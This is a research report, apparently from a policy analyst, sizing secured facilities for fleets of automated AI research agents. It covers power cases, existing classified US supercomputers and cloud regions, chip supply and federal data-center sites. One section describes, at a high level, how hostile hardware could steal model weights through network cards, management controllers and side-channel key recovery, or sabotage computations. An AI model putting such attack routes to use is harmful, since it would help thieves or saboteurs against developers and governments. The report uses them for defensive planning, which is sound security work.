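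How much of this computing must stay in the secure facility depends on what the owner wants to protect. Experiments that train or test the strongest model need its weights, so they have to run inside. These include reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of computing because the model makes many attempts at each task. Experiments on small models could run in an ordinary data center without exposing the weights. But they might reveal the developer's methods, and the agents would need a way to send jobs out of the secure network and get results back. Thiergart and colleagues avoid these problems by keeping experiments on the air-gapped network, which makes the secure facility much larger.

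Developers' actual computing budgets show how much an automated research fleet could need. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its computing in terms of power. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that research and training took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, and serving users the other half. At that share, research and training would account for about 950 MW of the year-end total. In 2024, research and training took a larger share, most of which went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produced new models.

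Anthropic split its computing spending in a similar way. In 2025 it spent $4.1 billion on research and training and about $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to press reports that Epoch AI compiled. Both companies are much larger now, and serving customers may take a larger share of their computing spending.

### Low, middle and high cases

New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, is the largest AI data center now operating by IT power, at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has 824 MW. About 80% of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order is uncertain. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

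Colossus 2 could power about 430,000 GB300s if SpaceX used all 946 MW for them. Those chips could run 25 million agents at the benchmark rate, but only 75,000 to 220,000 at the rate that OpenAI's spending implies. This range is too wide for planning, so the three cases below start from power and the work that a developer wants to move into a secured facility.

In the **low case (10 MW)**, the facility runs only agents and uses roughly what 1,000 OpenAI researchers used in August 2026. All experiments, including those on the strongest model, run outside the facility unless the developer gives up some of its agents to make room.

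In the **middle case (100 MW)**, the facility runs the same agents and the experiments they start, with some room for growth. With Dean's ratios, agents would use 12 to 22 MW and experiments the rest. A developer that ran its experiments elsewhere could run ten times as many agents as in the low case.

In the **high case (1 GW)**, a leading developer moves its whole research program, including training runs, into government-secured facilities. That much power is close to what OpenAI used for research and training at the end of 2025.

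| Case | Accelerators (GB300) | Share of New Carlisle's power | Agents, at a tenth of the benchmark rate | Agents, at OpenAI's implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 10 MW | 4,500 | 1% | 26,000 | 800 to 2,400 |
| Middle, 100 MW | 45,000 | 10% | 260,000 | 8,000 to 24,000 |
| High, 1 GW | 450,000 | 96% | 2.6 million | 80,000 to 240,000 |

The agent counts assume a site runs no experiments, so they are upper limits for the middle and high cases. The power figures leave out cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI adds about 20% for sites run by the biggest cloud companies and 40% for others, so the high case needs a supply of 1.2 to 1.4 GW.

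Even the high case may be too small for a leading developer today. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing in all of 2025. Unless serving customers used nearly all of the increase, its research probably now uses more than a gigawatt. A developer could run agents working on separate tasks at several distant sites, but a large training run is easier to manage with all its chips in one place.

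## What secured computing exists now

The United States has large computers in buildings approved for secret work, but the sizes of only a few are public. Two of the best documented, both at nuclear weapons laboratories, together draw about 32 MW, about three times the low case of 10 MW and a third of the middle case. Cloud companies run additional classified computing and have promised far more, but they have not disclosed the size of their existing sites. The Energy Department is also buying many modern accelerators, but mostly for open-science machines that do no secret work.

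### The weapons laboratories

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the larger of the two. NNSA, the nuclear security agency, uses it to simulate nuclear weapons, which the United States stopped testing with explosions in 1992. It has more than 44,000 AMD processing units, according to ScienceBlog's *El Capitan Supercomputer Dominates Three Global Rankings*. In June, TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, placed it second in the world and listed its power draw as 29.7 MW. TOP500's top ten was the same in November.

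Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, is much smaller. It has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchips, each with an accelerator of the same generation as the H200 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). At El Capitan's rate of about 0.7 kW per accelerator, Venado would need roughly 2 MW. It opened in 2024 for unclassified science and moved to a classified network the next year.

Los Alamos will get two more machines, Mission and Vision. NNSA (2026) announced in July that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build both on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin system. *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the agency expects Mission to be fully running in 2027 and Vision in 2028. The Energy Department first announced the machines in October 2025, so the expected time from announcement to full use is about two or three years.

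NNSA's July announcement gives no chip count or power for either machine and doesn't specify which will do classified work. One of them may stay unclassified, since Los Alamos wrote in 2025 that its next AI machine would be for basic science. Vera Rubin chips should run far more agents per megawatt than Venado's, but the laboratory is buying them for its own simulations and research.

### OpenAI's model on Venado

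Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is the best public example of a frontier model inside a government-owned classified facility. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* reports that the company agreed to work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado. Scientists from the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, would share the machine. Los Alamos already planned to move it to a classified network.

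In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed guards, brought the weights of o3, then the company's newest reasoning model, to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to a Vox passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that the model moved to a classified network in August. Since then, it has had access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons.

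Carrying the weights by hand suits a closed network because even a model of several terabytes fits on a few drives, so it can be delivered without an outside connection. The guards protect the drives in transit, and the network's isolation protects the weights afterward. The laboratory did not explain in its announcement how it keeps its own administrators from copying the weights, which would matter a great deal at SL5, where the attacker may have recruited an insider.

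The scientists use Venado to study how plutonium ages and to develop safeguards against biological threats, among other things. Gary Grider of Los Alamos told Vox that demand for the model was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

OpenAI, a leading developer, has been willing to hand over o3's weights, and the model works on a government machine. But the arrangement did little to protect o3 from theft, because OpenAI was selling access to it at the time and a thief could have targeted the same weights on commercial servers. The classified network was meant to protect the weapons data. Protecting a developer's strongest research model from theft would require keeping every copy inside secured facilities.

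Venado is also too small to be much of a test of running a research fleet. At the AgentPerf benchmark's rate of 1.4 agents per H200, the whole machine could serve about 3,600 agents, or about 360 at a tenth of that rate. Both estimates assume that the laboratory would stop using it for simulations.

A research fleet would also need new weights far more often than Los Alamos does. OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks before Los Alamos announced that o3 was running on Venado. A weapons scientist can do useful work with last year's model, but an AI developer's agents help build the next one and have to test new versions as they come out of training. Unless that training happens on the same closed network, couriers would constantly be bringing in drives with new weights.

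Putting an AI developer next to a weapons program creates risks for both. In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that attackers can get into air-gapped networks and that the unclassified research systems around them are not sealed. A spy looking for commercial AI secrets in those systems could also learn about nuclear work. The US government might then mistake the theft for an attack on its nuclear program and respond much more strongly than it would to commercial theft. That prospect could deter some attackers, as CSIS notes, but it also makes a weapons laboratory a dangerous place to keep AI secrets that rivals want to steal.

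### Machines for open science

The Energy Department's science laboratories have more computing power than the weapons laboratories, and none of the machines below is classified. The two largest now running are Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which draws 24.6 MW, and Aurora at Argonne in Illinois, which draws 38.7 MW. Both use older chips chosen largely for scientific simulation.

Newer machines are coming through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Lux, at Oak Ridge, is the first to go live, as Amir (2026) reported on November 20 in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. The Department of Energy had aimed for early 2026, according to TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers*. Lux was still under construction in July, and StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission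 Supercomputer* gave October as the expected start for funded projects.

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs Lux, says the machine has more than 4,000 AMD MI355X accelerators and that AMD is investing in it alongside the department. At about 2 kilowatts each, the accelerators would draw about 8 megawatts, slightly less than the low case. Their combined memory is 1.1 petabytes, enough for about 1,100 copies of a one-terabyte model, though a working system would need much of that space for the agents' cached text.

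Lux entered the TOP500 at number 14 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). That rank is a poor guide to its value for AI, because the TOP500 compares machines on the high-precision arithmetic that simulations need. By that measure, El Capitan's peak speed is nine times that of Lux. AI models can run on much lower-precision arithmetic, which Lux performs more than 120 times faster than high-precision arithmetic.

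The same deal between AMD and the department, worth $1 billion, also pays for Discovery, a larger Oak Ridge machine due in 2028.

Argonne's two machines would be bigger. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes Equinox, with 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell accelerators (the same generation as the GB300), and Solstice, with 100,000. At 2 kilowatts per chip, Equinox would draw about 20 MW and Solstice about 200 MW. The department expected Equinox to open in 2026. It had probably not opened by late November, because Lux was then the first Genesis Mission machine to go live.

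Solstice alone would have twice the power of the middle case, but it's too uncertain to count. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood says it's unclear who is paying for the machine, where it will be located and what research it is for.

The government can move an open machine onto a classified network, as it did with Venado about a year after installation. But Los Alamos had planned that move from the beginning, and Venado is about a hundredth the size of Solstice. Argonne is also building its machines with Oracle, a cloud company whose staff and network links would need approval too.

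### Classified cloud regions

Commercial companies own the other main supply of classified computing. A cloud region is a group of data centers that a company runs as one site. Amazon opened its first Top Secret region in 2014, and it was the first air-gapped commercial cloud approved for classified work. Amazon opened its first Secret region in 2017 and had added a second region of each type by 2025. It publishes this history but not the regions' power or number of accelerators.

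Amazon's planned expansion is much larger than anything at the national laboratories. In late 2025 the company announced it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 GW of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers. The new data centers will serve its Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, which is for sensitive but unclassified work, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*.

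Amazon has not disclosed how much of the 1.3 GW will be classified. A tenth would be 130 MW, which is still more than the middle case, and two-thirds would be about 870 MW. More than three-quarters of the expansion would have to be classified to reach the high case. If Amazon's total includes power for cooling, even the full 1.3 GW might fall slightly short of the high case.

A developer could not use any of this capacity today. Amazon planned to break ground in 2026 and gave no completion date. It also intends the new data centers for federal agencies, which would have to give up space for a developer's fleet. Still, Amazon has shown with its New Carlisle site for Anthropic that it can build commercial data centers at this scale.

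In June 2026, Amazon launched a Secret cloud for companies' classified work (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). This is closer to what an AI developer would need, because its customers are companies rather than agencies. But a developer's own research is not classified unless the government classifies it, and a developer without a government sponsor might not qualify to use it.

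The same set of announcements included up to $1 billion in cloud credits for US intelligence agencies, which gives a rough idea of the scale of demand. At the mid-2025 price of $3.96 an hour, $1 billion would rent about 29,000 GB300 chips for a year, or 63 MW of computing. The agencies will probably get much less AI computing than that, because classified computing presumably costs more than the commercial rate and they also need storage, databases and ordinary servers.

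NNSA has its own cloud with Amazon that handles Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the legal category for information about nuclear weapons design. NNSA calls the cloud the first with "enterprise authorization" for such data, and will use it to connect its laboratories, factories and other sites. The agency's first Genesis Mission projects will run there. NNSA has not said how much computing capacity the cloud has.

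A developer could copy the division of work in the CoreWeave and Leidos plan. CoreWeave supplies the AI cloud, and Leidos handles accreditation, secure design and cyber defense, which a commercial cloud company cannot easily do alone. Constantin concludes that clearance, rather than chips, is the constraint in this market. That may be true for spy agencies that want a few thousand accelerators, but it may not be for a gigawatt fleet, which would need about 450,000.

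Microsoft and Google sell classified computing too. Microsoft has Secret and Top Secret versions of its Azure cloud, and Google offers an air-gapped version of its cloud that can run in a customer's building. Neither company publicly reports this capacity separately from the rest of its cloud.

### The total against the three cases

| Machine or region | Accelerators | IT power | Approved for secret work? | Status in December 2026 |
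|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 44,000 | 30 MW | Yes | Running |
| Venado | 2,560 | About 2 MW | Yes | Running |
| Mission and Vision | Not published | Not published | Not specified | Due in 2027 and 2028 |
| Frontier and Aurora | Older types | 63 MW | No | Running |
| Lux | 4,000 | About 8 MW | No | Running since November |
| Equinox | 10,000 | About 20 MW | No | Due in 2026; probably not open |
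| Solstice | 100,000 | About 200 MW | No | No date |
| Discovery | Not published | Not published | No | Due in 2028 |
| Amazon's existing Secret and Top Secret regions | Not published | Not published | Yes | Running |
| Amazon's government expansion | Not published | Up to 1,300 MW | Partly | Ground-breaking planned for 2026 |

El Capitan and Venado exceed the low case in power but may fall short of it in the number of agents they could run. If all 46,600 of their accelerators performed like an H200 in the AgentPerf test, they would serve about 65,000 agents. The low case needs 4,500 GB300s, which would serve about 260,000 agents at the benchmark rate. The real gap is probably smaller, since the test favored the GB300. Even so, a developer that wanted to run the low case would do better with a small new machine than with all of El Capitan.

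NNSA also needs both machines for weapons work, so it could lend them to a developer in an emergency only by stopping simulations that the nuclear program depends on. The weapons laboratories therefore have almost no spare capacity that a developer could use immediately, and the spare capacity in the clouds is unknown.

Other governments publish even less. China's LineShine, which leads the TOP500, draws 42.2 MW, but it belongs to a public supercomputing center in Shenzhen and runs entirely on ordinary processors. Germany's JUPITER (15.8 MW) and Japan's Fugaku (29.9 MW) are also public research machines. Owners choose whether to submit their computers to the list, so governments can easily keep military machines off it. Britain, France and China maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions, and presumably run classified computers to do so.

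The United States could also have a good deal of secret computing, both in the intelligence agencies' own machines and in companies' classified regions, none of which have a publicly known size. An agency could have bought the middle case's 45,000 GB300s through contractors with few outsiders noticing. The purchase would have been just over 1% of the GB200s and GB300s that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025.

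A hidden fleet the size of the high case is much less plausible. It would have taken 13% of those chips and would need more than a gigawatt of power, which utilities, suppliers and rival buyers would almost certainly notice. Amazon described its expansion as the "first-ever" infrastructure built specifically for the government's AI and supercomputing. This is a sales claim, but it would have been hard to make to customers who already owned a classified AI site of that size.

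## Getting enough trusted chips

An owner can fill a secured facility with new accelerators or take over ones that companies already run. Chip makers produce enough for either route, even for the high case of 1 GW. Finding chips that a defender could trust against the SL5 attacker is much harder, and the defender would have the least reason to trust chips obtained the fastest way.

### Buying new accelerators

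Analysts compare accelerators by converting them into NVIDIA H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. A B300, the accelerator in a GB300 system, is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s and costs about $43,000, according to Epoch AI. The high case's 450,000 GB300s come to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The measure ignores memory, which matters a lot for running agents, but it is good enough for comparing an order with the world's supply.

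Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The stock tripled in 2025, so makers sold about 13 million that year. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). At that pace, 2026 sales would be about 33 million. A separate count, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, lists shipments of about 4.5 million for the last quarter of 2025, and growth of 2.5-fold a year from there gives the same total for 2026.

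| Case | H100-equivalents | Share of 2026 output | World production time | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 10 MW | 11,000 | 0.03% | 3 hours | $190 million |
| Middle, 100 MW | 110,000 | 0.3% | 30 hours | $1.9 billion |
| High, 1 GW | 1.1 million | 3.4% | 12 days | $19 billion |

If only NVIDIA's chips were acceptable, the shares would be about 50% larger. Growth may also be slowing, though the signs Epoch AI sees of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's new Rubin chips. Neither correction would make the high case a large part of the world's output.

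Chips are only part of the cost of a facility. Amazon's 1 GW site for Anthropic at New Carlisle cost about $35 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the chip designer Broadcom described a first round of financing of $35 billion for another 1 GW deployment for Anthropic. Both sites use chips that cost less per unit of computing than NVIDIA's, so a 1 GW site using NVIDIA's GB300s would probably cost more.

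A new buyer would also join a long queue. Broadcom and its financial partners plan to supply more than 20 GW of computing to OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. A priority order could move the facility to the front, and if every supplier complied, even the high case would delay other customers by only about 12 days. But the order would bind only American companies, not the Taiwanese factories that make most of their chips. The order also would not relieve the shortages that limited production in 2025, which Epoch AI found were in memory and in advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit.

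Installation is quick by comparison. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to get delivered hardware into paid use, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. A secured facility would need extra time to inspect the hardware. If chips lose their value evenly over four years, the high case's chips lose about $1.2 billion for every three months they sit in a warehouse.

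### Taking over chips already in use

Five cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they use. A government that wanted to take over the chips either developer uses would also have to deal with the companies that own them.

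The high case, 1.1 million H100-equivalents, would have been a very large share of any one developer's computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was then using about 1.7 million, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.2 million, and that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million. The high case would have taken the entire half of OpenAI's fleet that did research and more than a quarter of the half that served customers. If OpenAI's capacity quadruples again in 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, 1.1 million H100-equivalents will be about a sixth of its fleet.

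The commercial loss depends on what the chips were used for before. A developer that moves its own research and chips into the facility loses only the time the move takes. At the 2025 rental price of $3.96 an hour, three months without the high case's chips would cost about $3.9 billion. The loss is much larger if the chips were serving customers. Renting them for a year would cost about $16 billion, and a developer would sell their output for $26 billion to $78 billion at gross margins of 40% to 80%.

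Those sales would be hard to replace, because spare capacity is scarce. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% that year, and that Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. The government could spare the leading developers by taking chips used for other work, such as choosing posts and advertisements for Meta's users. The five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But the owners of those other chips could demand compensation on the same grounds.

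Taking over existing servers avoids the wait for delivery, and in a war over Taiwan it might be the only option. The United States has a large stock to draw on, since 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up there, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But these servers are harder to trust than new ones, which a buyer can track from the factory. A server that has spent a year in an ordinary data center has been within reach of unvetted technicians and usually connected to outside networks.

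A developer could avoid much of this by sending part of its next chip delivery to the secured facility. It would give up some growth rather than existing business, and the chips would be new. One gigawatt is about a twentieth of what Broadcom and its partners plan for OpenAI and Anthropic by 2028.

### Epoch AI's national project

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (Epoch AI, July 2025) estimated how much computing the US government could gather by the end of 2027 if it both bought new chips and took over private ones. They based the budget on peak spending in two past programs. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of the country's annual output at its peak, and the same share of today's output is about $122 billion. NASA's budget peaked at 0.8% during the Apollo program, which is equivalent to about $244 billion today.

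They assumed that the project would spend the Apollo share for three years, with 80% going to hardware, and that a dollar would buy 30% more computing each year. The three years together would therefore buy as much computing as four years at the first year's prices. At 22 billion operations per second per dollar, that comes to roughly 17 million H100s. Running for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, these chips could complete a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

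The better-known figure of 27 million H100-equivalents comes from a second calculation, based on the AI hardware market. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware in the United States at about $99 billion after depreciation. They used NVIDIA's sales trend to project new purchases of about $230 billion a year, and assumed that the project would take over nearly all of it. They estimated that putting existing chips under one organization would by itself bring larger training runs forward by about a year.

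The market has since outgrown both calculations. If 2026 sales reach 33 million H100-equivalents and the American share holds, the United States will have bought about 38 million by the end of the year. Part of the difference is that Berg and Ho counted only NVIDIA's chips, but the country still seems likely to reach their total about a year early. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, four times the Apollo budget. A government with $244 billion a year could no longer expect to outspend the industry, but it could easily afford the high case, which needs about a twenty-fourth of the 27 million.

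### The power figure

Berg and Ho concluded that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, but their inputs suggest about 38 GW. They start from a server that holds eight H100s and draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. At that rate, 27 million chips would draw 34 GW, and their 10% allowance for cooling and other overhead raises the total to 38 GW.

The power estimate falls from 38 GW to 7.4 GW, about a fivefold reduction. It assumes that new chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, but at that rate a fivefold gain takes almost five years, and most of the project's chips would be less than three years newer than the H100 baseline. The rest of the reduction appears to come from multiplying by 0.4, the share of peak arithmetic that a training run is expected to use. Without that factor, the project would need about 18.5 GW.

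The factor belongs in the estimate of how much work the chips do, but it is a poor guide to their electricity use. A chip waiting for data does no useful arithmetic, yet its memory, its links to other chips and much of its circuitry still draw power. Servers rarely draw their full rated power all the time, so the true average is probably somewhat below 18.5 GW, but it should be much closer to 18.5 GW than to 7.4 GW. The site's builder also has to plan for the peak.

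Epoch AI's later data also support a higher figure. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that just over 15 million H100-equivalents would draw more than 10 GW before overhead for servers and buildings. At that rate, 27 million would draw 18 GW for the chips alone, and a whole facility needs about twice its chips' rated power. If every chip were a GB300, the computers would draw about 24 GW. Even 18.5 GW would therefore be enough only if the average chip were about 40% more efficient than a GB300, which would require many Rubin chips or similar. The correction matters for feasibility because Berg and Ho proposed to supply the project from 8.8 GW of gas plants planned for 2027, less than half of 18.5 GW.

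The calculation also assumes a single training run, with all the chips in one place for 100 days, because that is the hardest case for the power supply. A research fleet runs all year, can be spread across sites, and may operate at far below 40% of peak arithmetic speed when memory is the limit. The 27 million figure is a useful measure of how many chips a government could gather, but it doesn't show how many agents those chips could run.

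### What a hostile component could do

Harris and Harris warn that a project built from the current supply chain could put Chinese "trojan horses" deep inside its data centers. They are concerned about much more than the accelerators made and packaged in Taiwan. A server contains many smaller computers, each running firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device.

Two of these small computers would be especially useful to a spy. The network card handles data moving between servers, including the weights when the owner loads a new model. The management controller lets an administrator restart or repair a server remotely, even when its main processors are off. It usually has its own network connection, so an attacker who controls it can work underneath the software that protects the rest of the server. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and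 Strategy report with input from 21 security experts, lists the management network as one route by which a thief could remove weights. It also lists cables, cooling and power equipment among the parts that an attacker could alter before installation.

A secured facility would make some of these attacks harder, since terabytes of weights are difficult to move past an air gap and a cap on outgoing traffic. These barriers protect encryption keys less well, because keys are tiny. An attacker who measures a chip's electromagnetic emissions or power use might recover a key and then decrypt a copy of the weights stolen from somewhere else, such as a backup drive.

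An air gap offers even less protection against sabotage, because a part can be designed to fail on a certain date or slightly corrupt calculations without any outside connection. In a research fleet, the damage could go unnoticed for a long time, since experiments often give disappointing results even without sabotage.

Harris and Harris think the project should go ahead anyway, with mitigations that involve "hard trade-offs". They want security designed in from the start and counterintelligence operations that disrupt rival projects. IAPS recommends that governments first map which components come from China, then shift those supply chains to more trusted places. In the United States, the Commerce Department could use trade rules to discourage the use of Chinese parts. IAPS also warns that products made outside China can be compromised too.

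Inspection is faster but hard to do well at this scale. With four accelerators to a server, the high case has about 112,500 servers. Inspecting each one for an hour would occupy 56 technicians for a year, while the middle case would need about six. An hour is enough to check firmware against a known good copy but not to find a changed circuit inside a chip.

Because the facility would need only a small share of world output, its buyer could guard against tampering more cheaply by picking servers at random from large commercial batches. A spy could not know which ones to alter. To reach most of the chips in the middle case, the spy would have to tamper with hundreds of times as many that go to other customers, any of whom might notice. Random purchase fails if every unit has the flaw, for instance because someone slipped it into the design or the official firmware. In the high case, the buyer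 may also need so many chips that it has to order whole production runs, so a spy would know where they are going.

### What SL5 needs from the hardware

The SL5 Task Force requires keeping unsigned code away from the weights. To do this, each device needs secure boot, which checks the signature on its firmware before starting it, and attestation, which lets the device prove to another machine what it is running. RAND also recommends confidential computing, a set of features that keep the weights encrypted or sealed off from the rest of the server while the model runs. NVIDIA has offered confidential computing and attestation on its main data center accelerators since the H100.

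These features protect best against an attacker who has taken over the server's software or its administrators' accounts. They are weaker against someone who altered the hardware, because a compromised chip could falsely attest that everything is in order. They also have to cover every device that can reach the weights, because secure boot on an accelerator gives limited protection if the management controller beside it accepts firmware from any source.

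Protection against leaking signals is less advanced. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is poorly defended against attacks that measure its emissions, and outside researchers struggle to test it because the designs are secret. IAPS wants governments to fund research on hardening the chips, including by funding two new program managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Until that research succeeds, an owner would have to shield the room or building instead.

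The cap on outgoing data is the simplest feature to add because it does not depend on the accelerator. An old network link that carries 100 megabits a second would take 22 hours to move one terabyte, whatever software ran at either end.

Apparently no accelerator on sale meets the whole list, and the missing features are part of the chip's design, which takes years to change. A developer that designs its own chips could add them more easily. Google already designs its own, and Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and nearly twice the high case, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip. But a developer that put SL5 features into its next design would still depend on outside factories to make it, and a facility that opened before those chips arrived would have to rely on physical,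 network and personnel security.

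## Power and land at federal sites

The accelerators in the high case would need 1.2 to 1.4 GW of electricity including cooling, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Since 2025 the federal government has offered companies land for data centers of that size and larger. Developers now plan 12.8 GW at or beside three Energy Department sites, about ten times what the high case needs. None of it is running yet, and the first 800 MW, in Ohio, should open in 2028. No developer has published plans to build any of these campuses for classified work.

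### How electricity reaches the chips

Most data centers buy power from the grid. The developer asks the local utility for a connection, and the utility and the regional grid operator study whether existing lines and power plants can handle the extra load. If they can't, someone has to build more power plants, lines or substations, where transformers lower the voltage for the site. An extra 100 MW may fit on existing lines, but a gigawatt usually doesn't.

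A developer that doesn't want to wait for a grid connection can generate power on site, usually with gas turbines. It then needs a pipeline, permits, turbines and spare generators to cover repairs. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, NNSA (2026) plans about 2 GW of generation for a 1 GW data center, though it also wants the project to make more power available to the grid.

The power company NextEra Energy plans up to 2.6 GW of batteries at Paducah, Kentucky, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The department doesn't say how long they could run at full power. If the full 2.6 GW can run for four hours, a common figure for grid batteries, it could supply the 1.8 GW campus for just under six hours. That would cover a daily peak or a short breakdown, but batteries don't generate electricity,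 so they couldn't replace a power plant that opens a year late.

Nuclear reactors provide steady power without a gas pipeline, but new ones generally take much longer to license and build than gas plants. The Savannah River plan therefore starts with gas and moves to nuclear later.

### What Washington can speed up

Land is the easiest thing for the government to provide because it already owns so much. The government can also shorten its own environmental reviews and use priority orders to get turbines and transformers sooner. It has much less control over the state regulators who approve power plants and electricity contracts, or over the engineering studies that come before a grid connection.

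President Trump's order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, signed in July 2025, deals mainly with the federal steps. It covers data centers that add more than 100 MW of load for AI, along with the power plants and lines that serve them. Only the middle and high cases would qualify. The order told agencies to look for categorical exclusions, which are types of project that can skip a detailed environmental review. It also told them to presume that a federal loan or grant for less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger such a review.

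The Permitting Council, which coordinates federal approvals for large projects, can now put a data center on a fast track with a public timetable. The order asked the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a standard permit for work in streams and wetlands, and the Environmental Protection Agency to make contaminated land easier to reuse. It directed the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments to offer sites. It also revoked President Biden's order on the same subject, including its security requirements for companies leasing federal land. Fist had already considered those requirements too weak.

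Building on federal land can add work as well as save it. A lease is a federal decision, so it may need its own environmental review, while a project on private land needs federal review only for specific permits. Several of the sites on offer are also former nuclear plants with contaminated soil and groundwater. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports that the government expects the cleanup at Paducah to last until 2065.

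### Portsmouth, Ohio

The Energy Department named 16 candidate sites for AI data centers in April 2025. In July it picked four of them, Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, and prepared to invite developers (Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). Its largest project is at another site, the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, Ohio. The department announced in March 2026 that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, would build a 10 GW campus there. The department is leasing the land to an SB Energy affiliate (Department of Energy fact sheet, 2026).

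OpenAI agreed in August to lease about 8 GW of the campus for 20 years. It expects the first 800 MW in 2028 and the rest in phases through 2032 (Forster, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, 2026). If the 800 MW includes cooling, about 570 to 670 MW would reach the computers, which is about six times the middle case and more than half of the high case.

These first buildings may not stand on federal land. SB Energy has applied for permits to build on private parcels outside the old plant, and in the autumn it cut the area from more than 1,000 acres to less than 500, partly because of a cultural site. Forster reported in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (2026) that the change delayed an Army Corps permit even though the project was on a federal fast track. SB Energy told him that it still plans to build 10 GW,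 split into several projects, and that construction of the first phase would begin before the end of 2026.

Draft terms that Pike County (2026) published in November describe up to 17 data center buildings on land "at and around" the campus. If 17 buildings shared 10 GW equally, each would draw about 590 MW, and the middle case would need roughly a quarter of that.

The date for the first phase is more believable than the later ones because OpenAI expects to power it mainly from the existing grid. The old enrichment plant used a great deal of electricity, and its closure left spare capacity on the transmission lines. The later phases depend on new gas plants. As of March, SoftBank planned to install about $33 billion of gas generation by the end of the decade, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Planning Giant Ohio AI Data Center Powered by Gas* (2026).

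By November the gas plants had made little progress. SB Energy described them in a securities filing as "not yet financed or constructed", according to *Route 23, Ohio*, from the investor newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). A 1.77 GW plant was waiting for state hearings in December and January, a 5 GW plant was still at the pre-application stage, and nobody had applied to build the pipeline. Satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land near the first two buildings but no foundations.

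### Paducah, Savannah River and the other sites

The investment firm Brookfield plans a 1.8 GW data center campus at Paducah, on the site of another former enrichment plant. NextEra would build 2 GW of gas generation alongside batteries. Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power contract. The Energy Department expects construction to finish in 2031 but has not said when the first buildings would open.

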